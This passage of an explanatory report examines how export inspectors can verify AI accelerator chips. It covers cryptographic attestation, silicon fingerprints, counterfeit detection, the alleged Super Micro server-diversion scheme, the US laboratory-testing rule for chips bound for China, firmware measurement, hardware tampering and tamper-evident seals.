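6. The laptop runs Verify(*Q*, *r* ‖ *m*, *s*), which succeeds only if the matching secret key signed this message with this random number.
7. The inspector looks up the chip's identity in the maker's records and checks that it belongs to a server on the shipping list.

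The random number *r* prevents a forger from passing the check by replaying a recorded reply. A 256-bit *r* has about 10⁷⁷ possible values, so a forger with a trillion recorded replies would have about a 1 in 10⁶⁵ chance of holding the right one.

A valid reply proves that a chip with that key answered after the inspector sent the number. If the key has never leaked and the maker issued its certificates honestly, the chip is genuine and the inspector knows which one it is. A forger would have to find a flaw in the chip's design that exposes the key, or extract the key from the silicon, which takes a well-equipped laboratory if it is possible at all.

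Each reply is evidence about only one chip. Suppose a shipping list shows 1,000 servers with eight accelerators each, and an inspector gets valid replies from ten servers. The inspector has then identified 80 chips, and the other 7,920 could be anywhere. Getting replies from every server would confirm the count. It would also expose an owner who moved the same machine between rooms, because its chips' identities would appear twice. Even then, the replies show only that the chips were available at the time of the test, and the owner could move them afterward.

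A signature also doesn't prove that the chip is inside the case in front of the inspector. An owner could put a cheap computer in a replica, have it forward the random number over the internet to the real server, and pass back the signature. If the real server were 2,500 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 25 milliseconds, since light in optical fibre travels about 200,000 kilometres a second. The inspector could look for that delay, but only if the chip's normal signing time varied by much less. It is simpler to unplug the network cables and run the test in a room that blocks radio signals.

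### Fingerprints in the silicon

A certificate is only as trustworthy as the company that issues it. That may not matter to an American official checking Nvidia chips, but it would matter to two rival states checking each other's chips. A government that controlled a chipmaker could order it to certify chips that didn't exist or to copy one chip's key into another. Inspectors would then want to identify each chip by a feature that nobody had assigned to it.

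A physical unclonable function, or PUF, is a circuit that turns tiny, accidental manufacturing differences between chips into a fingerprint. One common type uses ordinary memory cells. When the power comes on, each cell settles at 0 or 1 before any software writes to it. Because of the manufacturing differences, most cells tend to settle at the same value each time, and the pattern of values differs from chip to chip.

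The pattern is slightly noisy, so an inspector has to accept an approximate match. Suppose the inspector reads 256 cells when the chip leaves the factory, and later accepts it if no more than 64 have changed. If 5 to 10 per cent of cells flip between readings, the right chip will show about 13 to 26 changes. Each cell in a different chip has about an even chance of matching, so that chip will show about 128. If the cells are independent, the chance that a wrong chip passes is

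P(64 or fewer differences) = Σₖ₌₀⁶⁴ C(256, *k*) / 2²⁵⁶,

where C(256, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* cells out of 256. The total is less than one in a million billion.

Some manufacturers already use physical unclonable functions (PUFs) to protect device keys. The chip rebuilds the key from its fingerprint each time it starts, using stored correction data to remove the noise, so it keeps no permanent copy that a thief could read while the power is off. But the inspector still has to rely on the maker's certificate. To avoid that, inspectors from both states would have to take the first reading of the fingerprint together at the factory, keep the record secret and compare it with later readings. They would also need the maker's help, because commercial accelerators don't generally let outsiders read the raw fingerprint.

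The word "unclonable" is too strong. Some PUFs compare the speed of two signals along paths that the inspector selects, and in 2010 Ulrich Rührmair and colleagues showed that machine-learning models could predict the results of several such designs after seeing enough examples. In 2013 Clemens Helfmeier and colleagues copied a memory-based fingerprint by reading it from one chip and physically modifying the circuits of another. The copying took specialist laboratory equipment and was done on small chips, so it would be impractical for smuggling a single server, but a state trying to hide thousands of accelerators might consider it worthwhile.

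### What counterfeit electronics look like

Few criminals could make a working imitation of an H200, because hardly any factories in the world can produce such a chip. The more feasible fakes are replicas that don't work, cheaper chips with false markings, and genuine chips that carry another unit's identity. A smuggler would disguise an H200 as something less powerful to get it across a border, and would use worthless substitutes to fill a warehouse that is supposed to contain H200s.

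Buyers of military and aerospace parts have long dealt with false markings. Counterfeiters commonly take old chips from scrapped equipment, sand off the original print, recoat them and add the part number of a better chip. Laboratories look for sanding marks under a microscope, wipe the surface with solvent to see whether the coating comes off, and X-ray the part to compare its internal layout with that of a known genuine one. If they still have doubts, they can dissolve the package and read the markings on the silicon, which destroys the part.

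In 2012 the US Government Accountability Office reported on 16 military-grade parts that its investigators had bought online through a fictitious company. None was genuine. Tests indicated that 12 were counterfeit, and vendors supplied the other four in response to part numbers that the investigators had made up. A warehouse inspector could use the same method by asking to see a server with a serial number that the maker never shipped there. An honest warehouse would not find it, but one that forges labels might produce a server with that number. The test takes little effort, though it would not catch a smuggler who kept an accurate list of the serial numbers that should be there.

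Counterfeiters have also defeated electronic checks. In 2020, the Finnish security company F-Secure examined two counterfeit Cisco network switches and found that both could bypass the process meant to confirm that their software was authentic. The owner had noticed only because the switches stopped working after a software update. Such bypasses are a reason for inspectors to verify a signature on their own laptop instead of trusting a message on the server's screen that the server has passed.

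The most useful technique for a customs officer is probably to compare a server with one of the same model that is known to be genuine. The officer can check weight, connectors, board layout and X-ray images against it in a few minutes. These checks can expose a crude replica, but they can't distinguish one genuine server from another of the same model.

### The Super Micro case

On 19 March 2026, US prosecutors unsealed an indictment against three people connected with Super Micro. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw was a co-founder and board member, Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a general manager in its Taiwan office, and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was a contractor whom prosecutors call a "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, but Liaw denies the charges and no court has tried the case. What follows is the prosecutors' account.

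According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the defendants used a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1", as a false customer that ordered servers as if for its own use. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States and shipped them to its facilities in Taiwan, and from there they went to Company-1. A logistics firm then repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China. *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China*, a summary of the indictment, lists the chips as Nvidia's H100, H200 and B200.

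According to the indictment, Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers between 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that the scheme sent "massive quantities" of servers to China overall, but they give a figure only for late April to mid-May 2025, when they say at least $510 million worth of US-assembled servers went there. The $2.5 billion is a total for sales, so the value of the servers that reached China could be anywhere between the two figures.

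The timing of the spring shipments fits messages that prosecutors attribute to Liaw. *Supermicro—accused of smuggling $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips and servers* (Gerut, 2026) reports that Liaw wrote to an executive at Company-1 in January 2025 about export restrictions due that spring: "We need to speed these up before May 13!" Company-1 had ranked 11th among Super Micro's buyers in the 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million in revenue.

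Super Micro's compliance team had noticed the growing orders. It put shipments on hold and began audits, but Liaw and Chang allegedly worked to lift the holds. Chang also allegedly helped produce false leases that made it look as though Company-1 had enough data-centre space for its purchases. He is said to have arranged for a "friendly" auditor from within Super Micro for an audit in late 2024.

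The company planned a stricter audit for August 2025. By then the real servers had left for China, prosecutors say, so the defendants filled Company-1's warehouses with non-working dummy servers in Super Micro boxes. The U.S. Department of Justice says they staged thousands of dummies, while Gerut describes hundreds for this audit. Sun allegedly planned for about 100 workers, forklift drivers, meals and a 20-seat shuttle bus. He later told Liaw that the audit had covered 2,107 units in three warehouses. If these were eight-chip servers worth $300,000 each, they were worth about $630 million in total, or a quarter of everything Company-1 had bought. During the audit, according to the indictment, Super Micro's compliance employee was off-site at entertainment that Company-1 had paid for.

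In December 2025 the Commerce Department sent its own officer for a post-shipment verification, a check that exported goods are still with the declared buyer. Prosecutors say that Sun and another broker used some of the same replicas. Surveillance cameras recorded them using a hair dryer to remove labels and serial-number stickers and attach them to the boxes and dummy servers. They then repacked the replicas in Super Micro cartons. When the officer arrived, Sun allegedly introduced himself as "Michael" from Company-1's law firm and answered questions. The Justice Department describes this as an attempt to pass the inspection but does not say whether the officer was deceived.

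Sun pleaded guilty on 8 October 2026. He admitted four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and obstruct justice, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026). Constantin (2026), in *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*, reports that the plea was part of a deal with prosecutors and that a judge will sentence Sun in September 2027. Chang has not appeared in court. Liaw's trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027, according to Patel (2026), in *Supermicro Smuggling Fixer Ting-Wei Sun Pleads Guilty in Nvidia Chip Case*. Sun's plea makes it much more likely that the scheme existed, but it doesn't establish what Liaw or Chang did.

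Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro, which says that it is cooperating and that the defendants deceived it. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro promised a new CFO in December 2024*, reports that a board-led inquiry found no evidence that current senior managers knew about the scheme. The company has received a grand jury subpoena about its compliance programme and internal controls, so the investigation may extend beyond the three defendants.

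### Which checks would have exposed the replicas

If the allegations are true, the replicas were designed to pass a label inspection. The next table gives estimates of how each check would have performed on 1,000 boxed servers and how long a two-person team would need to check them all.

| Check | Would it have exposed the replicas? | Hours for 1,000 servers |
|---|---|---|
| Scan the carton labels | No | 4 |
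| Weigh every box | Only if the replicas had the wrong weight | 33 |
| Read the labels on the cases | Not by comparing numbers alone | 170 |
| Open the lids and read the boards | Probably, unless the replicas had convincing boards | 500 |
| Switch on every server | Yes, because the replicas did not work | 1,000 |
| Obtain signed replies from every accelerator | Yes, if the inspector cut off outside connections | 1,080 |

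The weighing estimate assumes two minutes a box. Most of the work in the last two rows is unpacking, lifting and connecting the servers, so an inspector who has already switched one on has little reason to skip the signed reply. Ten teams working eight-hour days could switch on all 1,000 servers in about 13 days, and getting the signed replies would add about one more day. Few rented warehouses have enough power for this, and an honest customer would object to having its machines out of use for so long.

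The officer in December wouldn't have needed to check every box. If most of the boxes held replicas, switching on five chosen at random would almost certainly have revealed the fraud within a day, and opening the lids first might have revealed it within minutes. The officer would have had to choose the boxes, because a host who chose them could have kept a few real servers to show the officer.

Better identifiers would have helped less in August, when the person responsible for the audit was allegedly away. Company employees may also have reasons to let a sale go through. In a separate case in Taiwan, PBS reported, prosecutors charged nine people, including Nvidia and Super Micro staff, over illegal AI server exports. According to a document from the prosecutors, company staff had to visit the customer for purchases of more than eight high-end servers. This rule depends on the honesty of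 the staff, and a buyer might avoid it by placing smaller orders.

Signed replies can make an inspection less dependent on whoever is in the warehouse. Super Micro's compliance office in California could have generated the random numbers and checked the returned signatures, which even a "friendly" auditor could not have forged. But the real servers were allegedly in China and presumably still working, so someone could have forwarded the random numbers to them and returned genuine signatures for every machine on the list. To rule that out, the company would have needed a person it trusted in the warehouse, watching a disconnected server produce the reply. The conspirators could then have passed only by keeping the real accelerators in the warehouse instead of selling them to buyers in China.

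## Testing performance and firmware on the bench

A signed reply identifies a chip but doesn't show how fast the chip runs. It helps check firmware only if the inspector knows what the reply should contain. Testing speed and firmware requires a test bench, a workplace with power, cooling and measuring software. Since January 2026 the United States has required a laboratory test before companies can send certain AI chips to China. This appears to be the first export rule of its kind.

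### The laboratory rule for China

The rule covers Nvidia's H200, AMD's MI325X and less powerful chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security reviews applications to send a chip to China or Macau case by case, instead of presuming refusal, if the chip's total processing performance (TPP) is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second (GB/s). Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip exchanges data with its memory.

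TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, but the easier policy applies only to exports from the United States, and the bureau still presumes refusal for chips sent from anywhere else. An exporter with a Chinese buyer therefore has to fly the chips to the United States, have a laboratory test them and fly them back across the Pacific. The chips incur a 25 per cent import duty on entry, which President Trump imposed by proclamation on 14 January, the day before the rule took effect. The law firm Covington (2026) noted that the duty would presumably apply even to chips imported only for testing. At an assumed but plausible price of $30,000 per chip, the duty is $7,500.

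The detour may have as much to do with revenue as with inspection. In December 2025 Trump promised the government a 25 per cent share of H200 sales, but the Export Control Reform Act bars the government from charging fees for export licences. Another law firm's analysis, ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, suggests the duty may be a way to collect the money without breaking that ban. The rule also requires testing to take place in the "customs territory" of the United States. For duty purposes, that territory excludes American free zones, where a laboratory could have run the same tests on untaxed chips. The detour also brings the chips within reach of American customs.

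The laboratory must have its headquarters in the United States, and no company from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo may control it. The laboratory can't own a stake in the exporter, the buyer or anyone else in the deal, or gain anything from the export except its testing fee. It must also have the expertise to check four figures in the licence application: TPP, memory bandwidth, memory capacity and interconnect bandwidth (the rate at which the chip exchanges data with the rest of the system). The exporter must also declare the chip's peak power consumption, but the rule doesn't require the laboratory to confirm it.

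The exporter chooses and pays the laboratory, then passes its certificate to the bureau. This gives the laboratory a reason to keep the exporter happy, a familiar problem in auditing. The bureau can withdraw a laboratory's qualification at any time and for any reason, which should discourage carelessness, but only if somebody checks the laboratory's work.

Testing "every shipment" also doesn't require testing every chip. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security says the laboratory may test a representative sample of its own choosing. This is sensible, because an exporter who chose the sample could submit only the chips most likely to pass. However, the rule sets no sample size, so a laboratory that tested eight chips out of 10,000 could arguably comply.

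According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026), the test verifies a product's "performance and security". The rule itself refers to performance specifications and to "technical capabilities and functions". It does not mention firmware, and its security requirements concern the buyer's premises and customer checks. A laboratory could probably satisfy the rule by certifying the four figures, without looking for altered components.

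### Few chips have crossed the border

Neither the bureau nor Nvidia appears to have published how many shipments laboratories have tested, which laboratories did the work or whether any chip failed. Sales figures give only a rough idea of how much testing has taken place. A Commerce Department official told Congress in February that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). By mid-July "very few" had shipped, according to the head of the bureau, quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

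Shipments then grew. The Next Web's *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue* (2026) reported that they brought in less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's $89 billion in quarterly data-centre revenue, or under $890 million. In the next quarter, which ended on 25 October, Nvidia sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, sales over the two quarters would total at most about 110,000 chips. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping the chips, without explaining why.

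China's own controls held up many of the chips. In January its government reportedly told companies it would approve H200 imports only in special cases, such as for research institutions. In August, Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*, based on a Financial Times report, said the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, was approving each purchase separately. ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 chips, a tenth of what their American licences reportedly allowed. Regulators wanted most of the rest kept in Hong Kong.

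Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong by early November. Morrison Foerster notes that US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China, so an exporter following the rule would have sent these chips through an American laboratory first. At $30,000 each, they would be worth $18 billion, more than five times Nvidia's licensed sales over the two quarters, so most may be unsold stock. If they passed through the United States, the duty would have been about $4.5 billion, which should be visible in American customs revenue. Checking that revenue would be a simple way to tell whether the chips took the required route, though it wouldn't show how carefully anyone tested them.

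### Calculating a chip's processing performance

The arithmetic of AI consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a running total. US rules count each of these steps as two operations. If a chip can do *M* trillion of them a second on numbers that are *b* bits long, then

TPP = 2 × *M* × *b*.

Makers usually count the same way, so 2 × *M* is the advertised number of operations per second, in trillions. If a chip works at several bit lengths, its TPP is the highest result. The H200 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers and half as many on 16-bit numbers, so both bit lengths give a TPP of about 15,832.

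The most prominent performance figure on a data sheet may not be the one the export rules use. Nvidia lists 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second for the H200, but a note says this assumes "sparsity", a technique for skipping calculations that involve zeros. The export rules use the figure without sparsity, which is half as large. An official who missed the note would calculate a TPP of 31,664 and wrongly conclude that the H200 was over the limit.

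These are the results from the makers' published specifications:

| Chip | 8-bit operations per second, in trillions | TPP | Memory bandwidth, GB/s | Below both limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 2,368 | 4,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 15,832 | 4,800 | Yes |
| AMD MI325X | 2,614.9 | 20,919 | 6,000 | Yes |
| Nvidia B200 | 4,500 | 36,000 | 8,000 | No |

The Blackwell-generation B200 far exceeds both limits. In some of Nvidia's rack systems, the same kind of chip gets more power and runs faster, at about 5,000 trillion operations per second, which raises its TPP to 40,000. So TPP depends on how the maker sets up the chip as well as on the silicon.

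The MI325X is only 0.4 per cent below the limit. Its peak speed comes from 304 computing units, each of which can do 4,096 operations per clock cycle, at 2.1 billion cycles a second:

304 × 4,096 × 2.1 billion ≈ 2,615 trillion.

If AMD raised the clock speed from 2,100 to 2,109 megahertz, the chip would no longer qualify. The H200's clock speed could rise by more before that chip stopped qualifying. Its advertised performance assumes 1,830 megahertz, and at the 1,980 megahertz that Nvidia lists for some other kinds of arithmetic, its TPP would be about 17,100.

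### What a benchmark can tell apart

A benchmark is a standard task that a laboratory times. For AI chips, an obvious choice is multiplying two large square matrices, which are grids of numbers. If each matrix has *n* rows and columns, the task takes about 2*n*³ operations, and dividing that number by the time gives the chip's measured speed. With *n* = 16,384, the task takes about 8.8 trillion operations. An H20 running at its theoretical peak would need about 30 milliseconds. In December 2024 the research firm SemiAnalysis measured about 1,280 trillion 8-bit operations a second on Nvidia's H100 and H200, fast enough to finish the task in about 7 milliseconds.

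That difference is large enough to expose an H200 declared as an H20. An H200 and an H100 have the same processing speed, so telling them apart requires a memory test. The H200 has 141 gigabytes of memory and a bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s, while the usual server version of the H100 has 80 gigabytes and about 3,350 GB/s. Filling the memory with random data and reading it back would confirm the capacity, and timing the transfer would give the bandwidth. Each test takes minutes once the server is running.

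But the rule requires the laboratory to confirm that the chip's performance is at or below the declared figures. This is harder, because a benchmark can only prove that the chip is at least as fast as the result. SemiAnalysis measured 1,280 trillion operations on the H200, about 65 per cent of its theoretical peak, and only about 990 trillion on AMD's MI300X, which has the same peak processing speed as the MI325X. Converted into TPP, these results would be about 10,200 for the H200 and 7,900 for the AMD chip, although the AMD chip has the higher official TPP. Much of the gap came from software, which both companies have since improved.

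Chips of the same model also differ in speed because of heat and small manufacturing differences. In 2022 Prasoon Sinha and colleagues tested graphics processors in several large computing clusters and found that performance varied by 8 per cent on average among identical models in the same cluster. A benchmark therefore cannot establish that an MI325X is 0.4 per cent below the limit. To confirm the official figure, a laboratory must find out how many computing units are active, what each can do per cycle and how fast the clock can run. It needs the maker's design documents for most of this.

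A seller could slow a chip down for the test so that it measures below the speed it can reach. A B200 held to 58 per cent of its full processing speed would fall just under the TPP limit. The laboratory might still recognise it because it has more memory than an H200 or because it can calculate with 4-bit numbers, which an H200 cannot do. If the product were new, the laboratory would have no familiar model to compare it with and would have to check whether the slowdown was permanent.

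Limits imposed by software can fail. In 2021 Nvidia sold a graphics card, the RTX 3060, that was supposed to run at about half speed when mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum. Within weeks the company accidentally released a driver (the program a computer uses to operate the card) that removed the limit in some configurations. A fuse that permanently disables part of the chip is much harder to undo. A laboratory should therefore record how the maker enforces each limit, because two chips with the same benchmark result may differ greatly in the performance a user could unlock.

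Nvidia has little to gain from shipping B200s to China disguised as H200s. Too many employees and customers would know, and the company would risk its export licences. For a well-known model from a large company, a quick benchmark and the maker's specifications are probably enough. This evidence would be much weaker if the seller and the chip designer were both working for a government that wanted to deceive the inspector.

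### Checking the firmware

Firmware can change a chip's speed limits, report false information or give an outsider access to the machine, so chipmakers protect it with digital signatures. Nvidia computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the firmware file, and signs it with a secret key. When an accelerator starts, a small program built permanently into the silicon checks the signature on the first piece of firmware and runs that piece only if the signature is valid. The first piece then checks the next, and so on. Engineers call this secure boot.

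Secure boot keeps out firmware that the maker didn't sign, but it doesn't tell an inspector which signed version is running. Measured boot provides that record. Before each piece of firmware runs, the chip calculates its hash and adds it to a running total:

*M*ₖ = H(*M*ₖ₋₁ ‖ H(*F*ₖ)),

where *F*ₖ is the *k*th piece, H is the hash function and ‖ means "joined to". If anyone changes one bit of any piece, or the order in which the pieces run, the final value will almost certainly be different. With a modern 384-bit hash, nobody knows a practical way to construct an altered file that produces the same value. Some devices keep one running total, while Nvidia's accelerators report a list of separate measurements for different parts.

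Nvidia publishes a program that checks these measurements. In outline, an inspector would use it as follows:

1. The inspector's laptop obtains and checks a signed reply from the accelerator, as it does to identify the chip. The reply contains the measurements.
2. The laptop reads from the reply which versions of the stored firmware and the driver the machine is using.
3. It obtains Nvidia's reference values for those versions. These come in signed files called reference integrity manifests, which list what each measurement should be.
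4. It checks Nvidia's signature on the files and makes sure that Nvidia hasn't withdrawn them.
5. It compares each measurement with its reference value and rejects the accelerator if any of them differ.

Nvidia also offers an online service that does the comparison. An inspector who runs the program locally doesn't have to trust the service, but still needs Nvidia's reference values. A match therefore shows only that the firmware is the version Nvidia approved, not that Nvidia was right to approve it.

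The accelerator stores only part of its firmware. The driver loads the rest from the server's disk each time the machine starts. If an inspector starts the server from a trusted drive, the loaded firmware comes from the inspector's own drive. The test result for the stored firmware remains useful afterward, but the buyer will load the rest from another disk, and it may be a different version.

Old firmware versions are another problem. Suppose Nvidia fixes a security flaw in version 5. Version 4 still has a valid signature, and its measurements still match the reference values for version 4. An attacker who reinstalls it brings back the flaw without forging anything. In 2023 the security company ESET described how criminals did this to Windows computers with a program called BlackLotus, which carried its own copy of an old Microsoft startup file. The file had a known flaw, but computers still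 accepted it as genuine.

To prevent this, a maker can build a counter out of fuses. The chip accepts firmware only if its version number is at least as high as the counter, and burning another fuse raises the counter permanently. The counter works only if the maker raises it after each serious fix, which makers can be reluctant to do because customers sometimes need to return to an older version. An inspector should therefore bring a list of acceptable versions instead of approving any version the chip accepts.

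### Flaws that a matching measurement leaves open

Code can be what the maker intended and still be unsafe. In 2018 the security researcher Kate Temkin disclosed a flaw in the permanent startup program of Nvidia's Tegra X1, the processor in the Nintendo Switch games console. Anyone with the console and a cable could run unauthorised software on it. Because the program was part of the silicon, Nvidia couldn't fix consoles already sold. Every affected chip had the correct startup code, so comparing it with the reference would not have revealed the flaw.

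A thief may also obtain a signing key. In 2022 the criminal group Lapsus$ stole data from Nvidia, including two certificates for signing Windows software, and attackers soon used the certificates to make malicious programs look legitimate. There is no public evidence that the group obtained the keys for accelerator firmware. If a thief had those keys, secure boot would accept the thief's firmware. Comparing the firmware's measurements with reference values would still expose it, unless the thief could also sign false reference values.

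An AI server has many other parts with their own firmware, including the management controller, network cards and power supplies, and a clean report from eight accelerators doesn't cover them. In September 2025 the security company Binarly described two ways to install malicious firmware on the management controllers of some Super Micro server boards. The controller was supposed to check that an update matched a signed hash, but Binarly found that an attacker could change the update's table of contents so that the controller hashed untouched code stored elsewhere in the file while the malicious code went into use. The attacker needed administrator access, which a seller or a forwarder's technician could easily have before delivery.

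In October 2025 a team from Georgia Tech, Purdue and the company Synkhronix published the TEE.fail attack. Using equipment that cost less than $1,000, they recorded the traffic between a server's main processor and its memory, and extracted secret keys that Intel and AMD processors use to prove that they are secure. They showed that someone with these keys could make a customer believe that work was running on a protected Nvidia accelerator when it wasn't. Inspectors therefore have a reason to test the machine as a whole, and another reason to disconnect it from outside networks.

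Independent experts can examine only part of Nvidia's system. When Zhongshu Gu and colleagues at IBM and Ohio State University studied the security mode on Nvidia's recent accelerators in 2025, they had to work out much of how it operates from experiments and the parts Nvidia has published. This secrecy hinders attackers, but it leaves inspectors more dependent on the company.

A bench test shows a machine's condition only on the day of the test. The buyer can install new firmware the following week, and someone handling the crate may do so earlier. A laboratory could record each machine's measurements so that an inspector at the destination can repeat the test and compare the results. Any difference would show that something had changed, most likely because of an ordinary update.

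### Added parts and altered silicon

Firmware checks can also miss hardware that an attacker has added to a board, because the added component doesn't have to report its presence. In 2018 *Businessweek* claimed that Chinese agents had put tiny spying chips on Super Micro server boards. Super Micro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced such a board. But such an attack is technically feasible. In 2019 the researcher Monta Elkins used about $200 worth of tools to solder a $2 chip onto the board of a Cisco firewall, a device that filters network traffic, and programmed the chip to give an attacker control.

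Comparing a machine with a genuine one exposes crude replicas and could also expose a crude addition. Looking inside packages and silicon takes much more work. The costs below are rough estimates for commercial laboratories and exclude the value of the chip.

| Method | What it can reveal | Cost per board or chip | Does the chip survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph the board and compare it with a genuine one | Parts on the surface that shouldn't be there | $50–100 | Yes |
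| Flat X-ray image | Parts and wiring hidden under other components | $100–500 | Yes |
| Three-dimensional X-ray scan | An extra chip or changed connections inside a package | $1,000–5,000 | Usually |
| Dissolve or cut open the package | Markings and the general layout of the silicon | $500–2,000 | No |
| Remove and photograph the silicon layer by layer | Changes to individual circuits | Probably millions of dollars | No |

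X-raying one board in every shipment would cost little compared with a $7,500 duty on each chip. It would be worth doing because someone tampering with goods in a warehouse can't redesign the silicon but can add a component, which an X-ray could show. Heat sinks and dense metal layers would still obscure some of the image.

Altering the silicon would require access to the design or the factory. Georg Becker and colleagues showed in 2013 that an attacker could weaken a chip's random-number generator by changing only the chemical treatment of a few transistors. The wiring looked unchanged, and the generator still passed the usual tests. Other researchers later found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes.

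The best evidence on detection comes from a 2023 experiment by Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany. One team made 40 small changes to the design files of four chips, and another compared the files with electron-microscope images of the chips. The second team found 37 changes and missed three, all on the most advanced chip, which used a 28-nanometre process, several generations older than the one TSMC uses for the H200. The comparison also raised about 500 false alarms across 1.5 million building blocks, or one in 3,000. If an H200, which has 80 billion transistors, had a billion such blocks, the same error rate would produce more than 300,000 false alarms, and an expert would have to examine each one.

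This method also needs the original design, which Nvidia would be reluctant to give to a laboratory and even more reluctant to give a foreign government. It tests only the chip it destroys. One thorough examination might be enough to reveal that a factory had altered every chip in the same way, but if the factory had altered only ten in 10,000, a single examined chip would have a 0.1 per cent chance of being one of them. Destructive testing is therefore better suited to checking a chip design once than to checking shipments at a border.

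### The buyer's fear of the inspector

A laboratory that inspects chips for hidden changes could also make such changes. The buyer of an H200 has to accept that strangers in another country opened the box, connected equipment to the chip and perhaps updated its firmware. China has some reason to worry about this. In 2014, the journalist Glenn Greenwald published documents leaked by Edward Snowden, including an internal account of how the US National Security Agency intercepted network equipment bound for foreign targets, installed surveillance devices, repacked the equipment and sent it on.

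Chinese officials have raised similar concerns about Nvidia's chips. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Nvidia said it expected to resume H20 sales, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company. The regulator asked Nvidia to explain the risk of "backdoors" in the H20, meaning hidden ways to access or control the chip, and to provide supporting documents. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking functions in exported chips, and claims by American experts that Nvidia already had mature technology for locating chips and shutting them down remotely.

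Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that they had no "kill switches" either and shouldn't, because hackers could exploit them. The regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. It may also have had commercial reasons for its questions, since the Chinese government wants companies to buy domestic chips. But buyers can't easily verify Nvidia's denial, because Nvidia signs the firmware and keeps much of the design secret. A future firmware update could also add a function that the chip doesn't have today.

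Some of the buyer's concerns about the laboratory would be easy to reduce. The laboratory could sell the chips it tested to American customers and send only untested chips from the same batch to China. If it tested 100 chips out of 10,000, the exporter would have to replace only 1 per cent of the order. A buyer's engineer could watch the tests through a window or by video. The buyer could record the firmware measurements and X-ray a few boards in Taiwan, then repeat both checks when the shipment arrived in China. These precautions would make it harder for an American agency to add a component or change the firmware during the detour. They wouldn't help if the maker had put a backdoor into the original design, because the chips would look the same before and after the trip.

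## Sealing and tracking a shipment after inspection

After a laboratory tests a server, someone in a forwarder's warehouse can remove its accelerators before the next inspection. The next inspector therefore has to repeat the tests, which takes two people about an hour per server, or have good evidence that nobody has opened the server since it was tested. Tamper-evident seals are meant to provide that evidence.

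Johnston (2006) explains in *Tamper-Indicating Seals* that a lock delays an intruder and an alarm alerts a guard, while a seal only leaves evidence of tampering for someone to find later. A seal is therefore useless unless someone comes back to examine it. A smuggler who never has to show a server to an inspector again can cut the seal off.

Buyers can use seals too. A Chinese company worried about the American laboratory could put its own seals on the packages of 10,000 chips in Taiwan. If the laboratory opened 100 of them for testing, the other 9,900 should reach China with their seals unbroken.

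### From one inspection to the next

In outline, the procedure has five steps:

1. The inspector photographs the seal, records its number and lists the serial numbers of the machines it will protect. A copy goes to an office that has no part in the shipment, so that nobody along the route can change the record.
2. The inspector closes every way into the enclosure and applies the seal.
3. Each person who takes over the crate checks the seal and signs a log with the time and place. This log is the chain of custody.
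4. At the next checkpoint, another inspector compares the seal with the photographs and, ideally, with an unused seal of the same type.
5. If the seal is damaged, missing or different, the inspector holds the crate, repeats the original tests and uses the log to find out who had the goods.

The second step is hard with an AI server. Its lid comes off, and on many models the fans, drives and power supplies slide out from the front or back. A seal on the lid is useless if someone can reach the accelerators through another opening. Nuclear inspectors have met the same problem. In 2002 Pacific Northwest National Laboratory examined the covers over storage positions at a Russian site for nuclear material and concluded that no internationally accepted seal would work adequately on them. The changes its staff had proposed to the covers would have cost too much and delayed construction. Server makers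 could avoid this problem by including a place for a seal in their designs, such as matching holes for a loop of wire.

The last step matters because rough handling can break a seal by accident. If inspectors routinely accept that explanation, a thief can break a seal and blame a forklift.

### Seals for trucks, crates and chips

| Seal | What it can protect | How an inspector reads it | Where |
|---|---|---|---|
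| Customs bolt seal | A truck or shipping container with lockable doors | Checks the number and looks for damage | On site |
| IAEA metal seal | Anything a wire loop can hold shut | Cuts it off and examines marks inside the cap | Headquarters in Vienna |
| IAEA field-verifiable seal | The same | Reads an etched pattern with a handheld device | On site |
| Passive fibre-optic seal | Anything a loop of optical fibre can hold shut | Photographs the pattern at the end of the fibres | On site |
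| Electronic fibre-optic seal | The same, including doors that staff open regularly | Downloads a record of each opening | On site, or remotely on some models |
| Random-pattern mark | A screw, seam or wire | Compares new and old photographs | On site |
| Tamper-responding enclosure | The accelerator and nearby circuits | Checks that a secret inside still exists | On site or remotely, in proposals |

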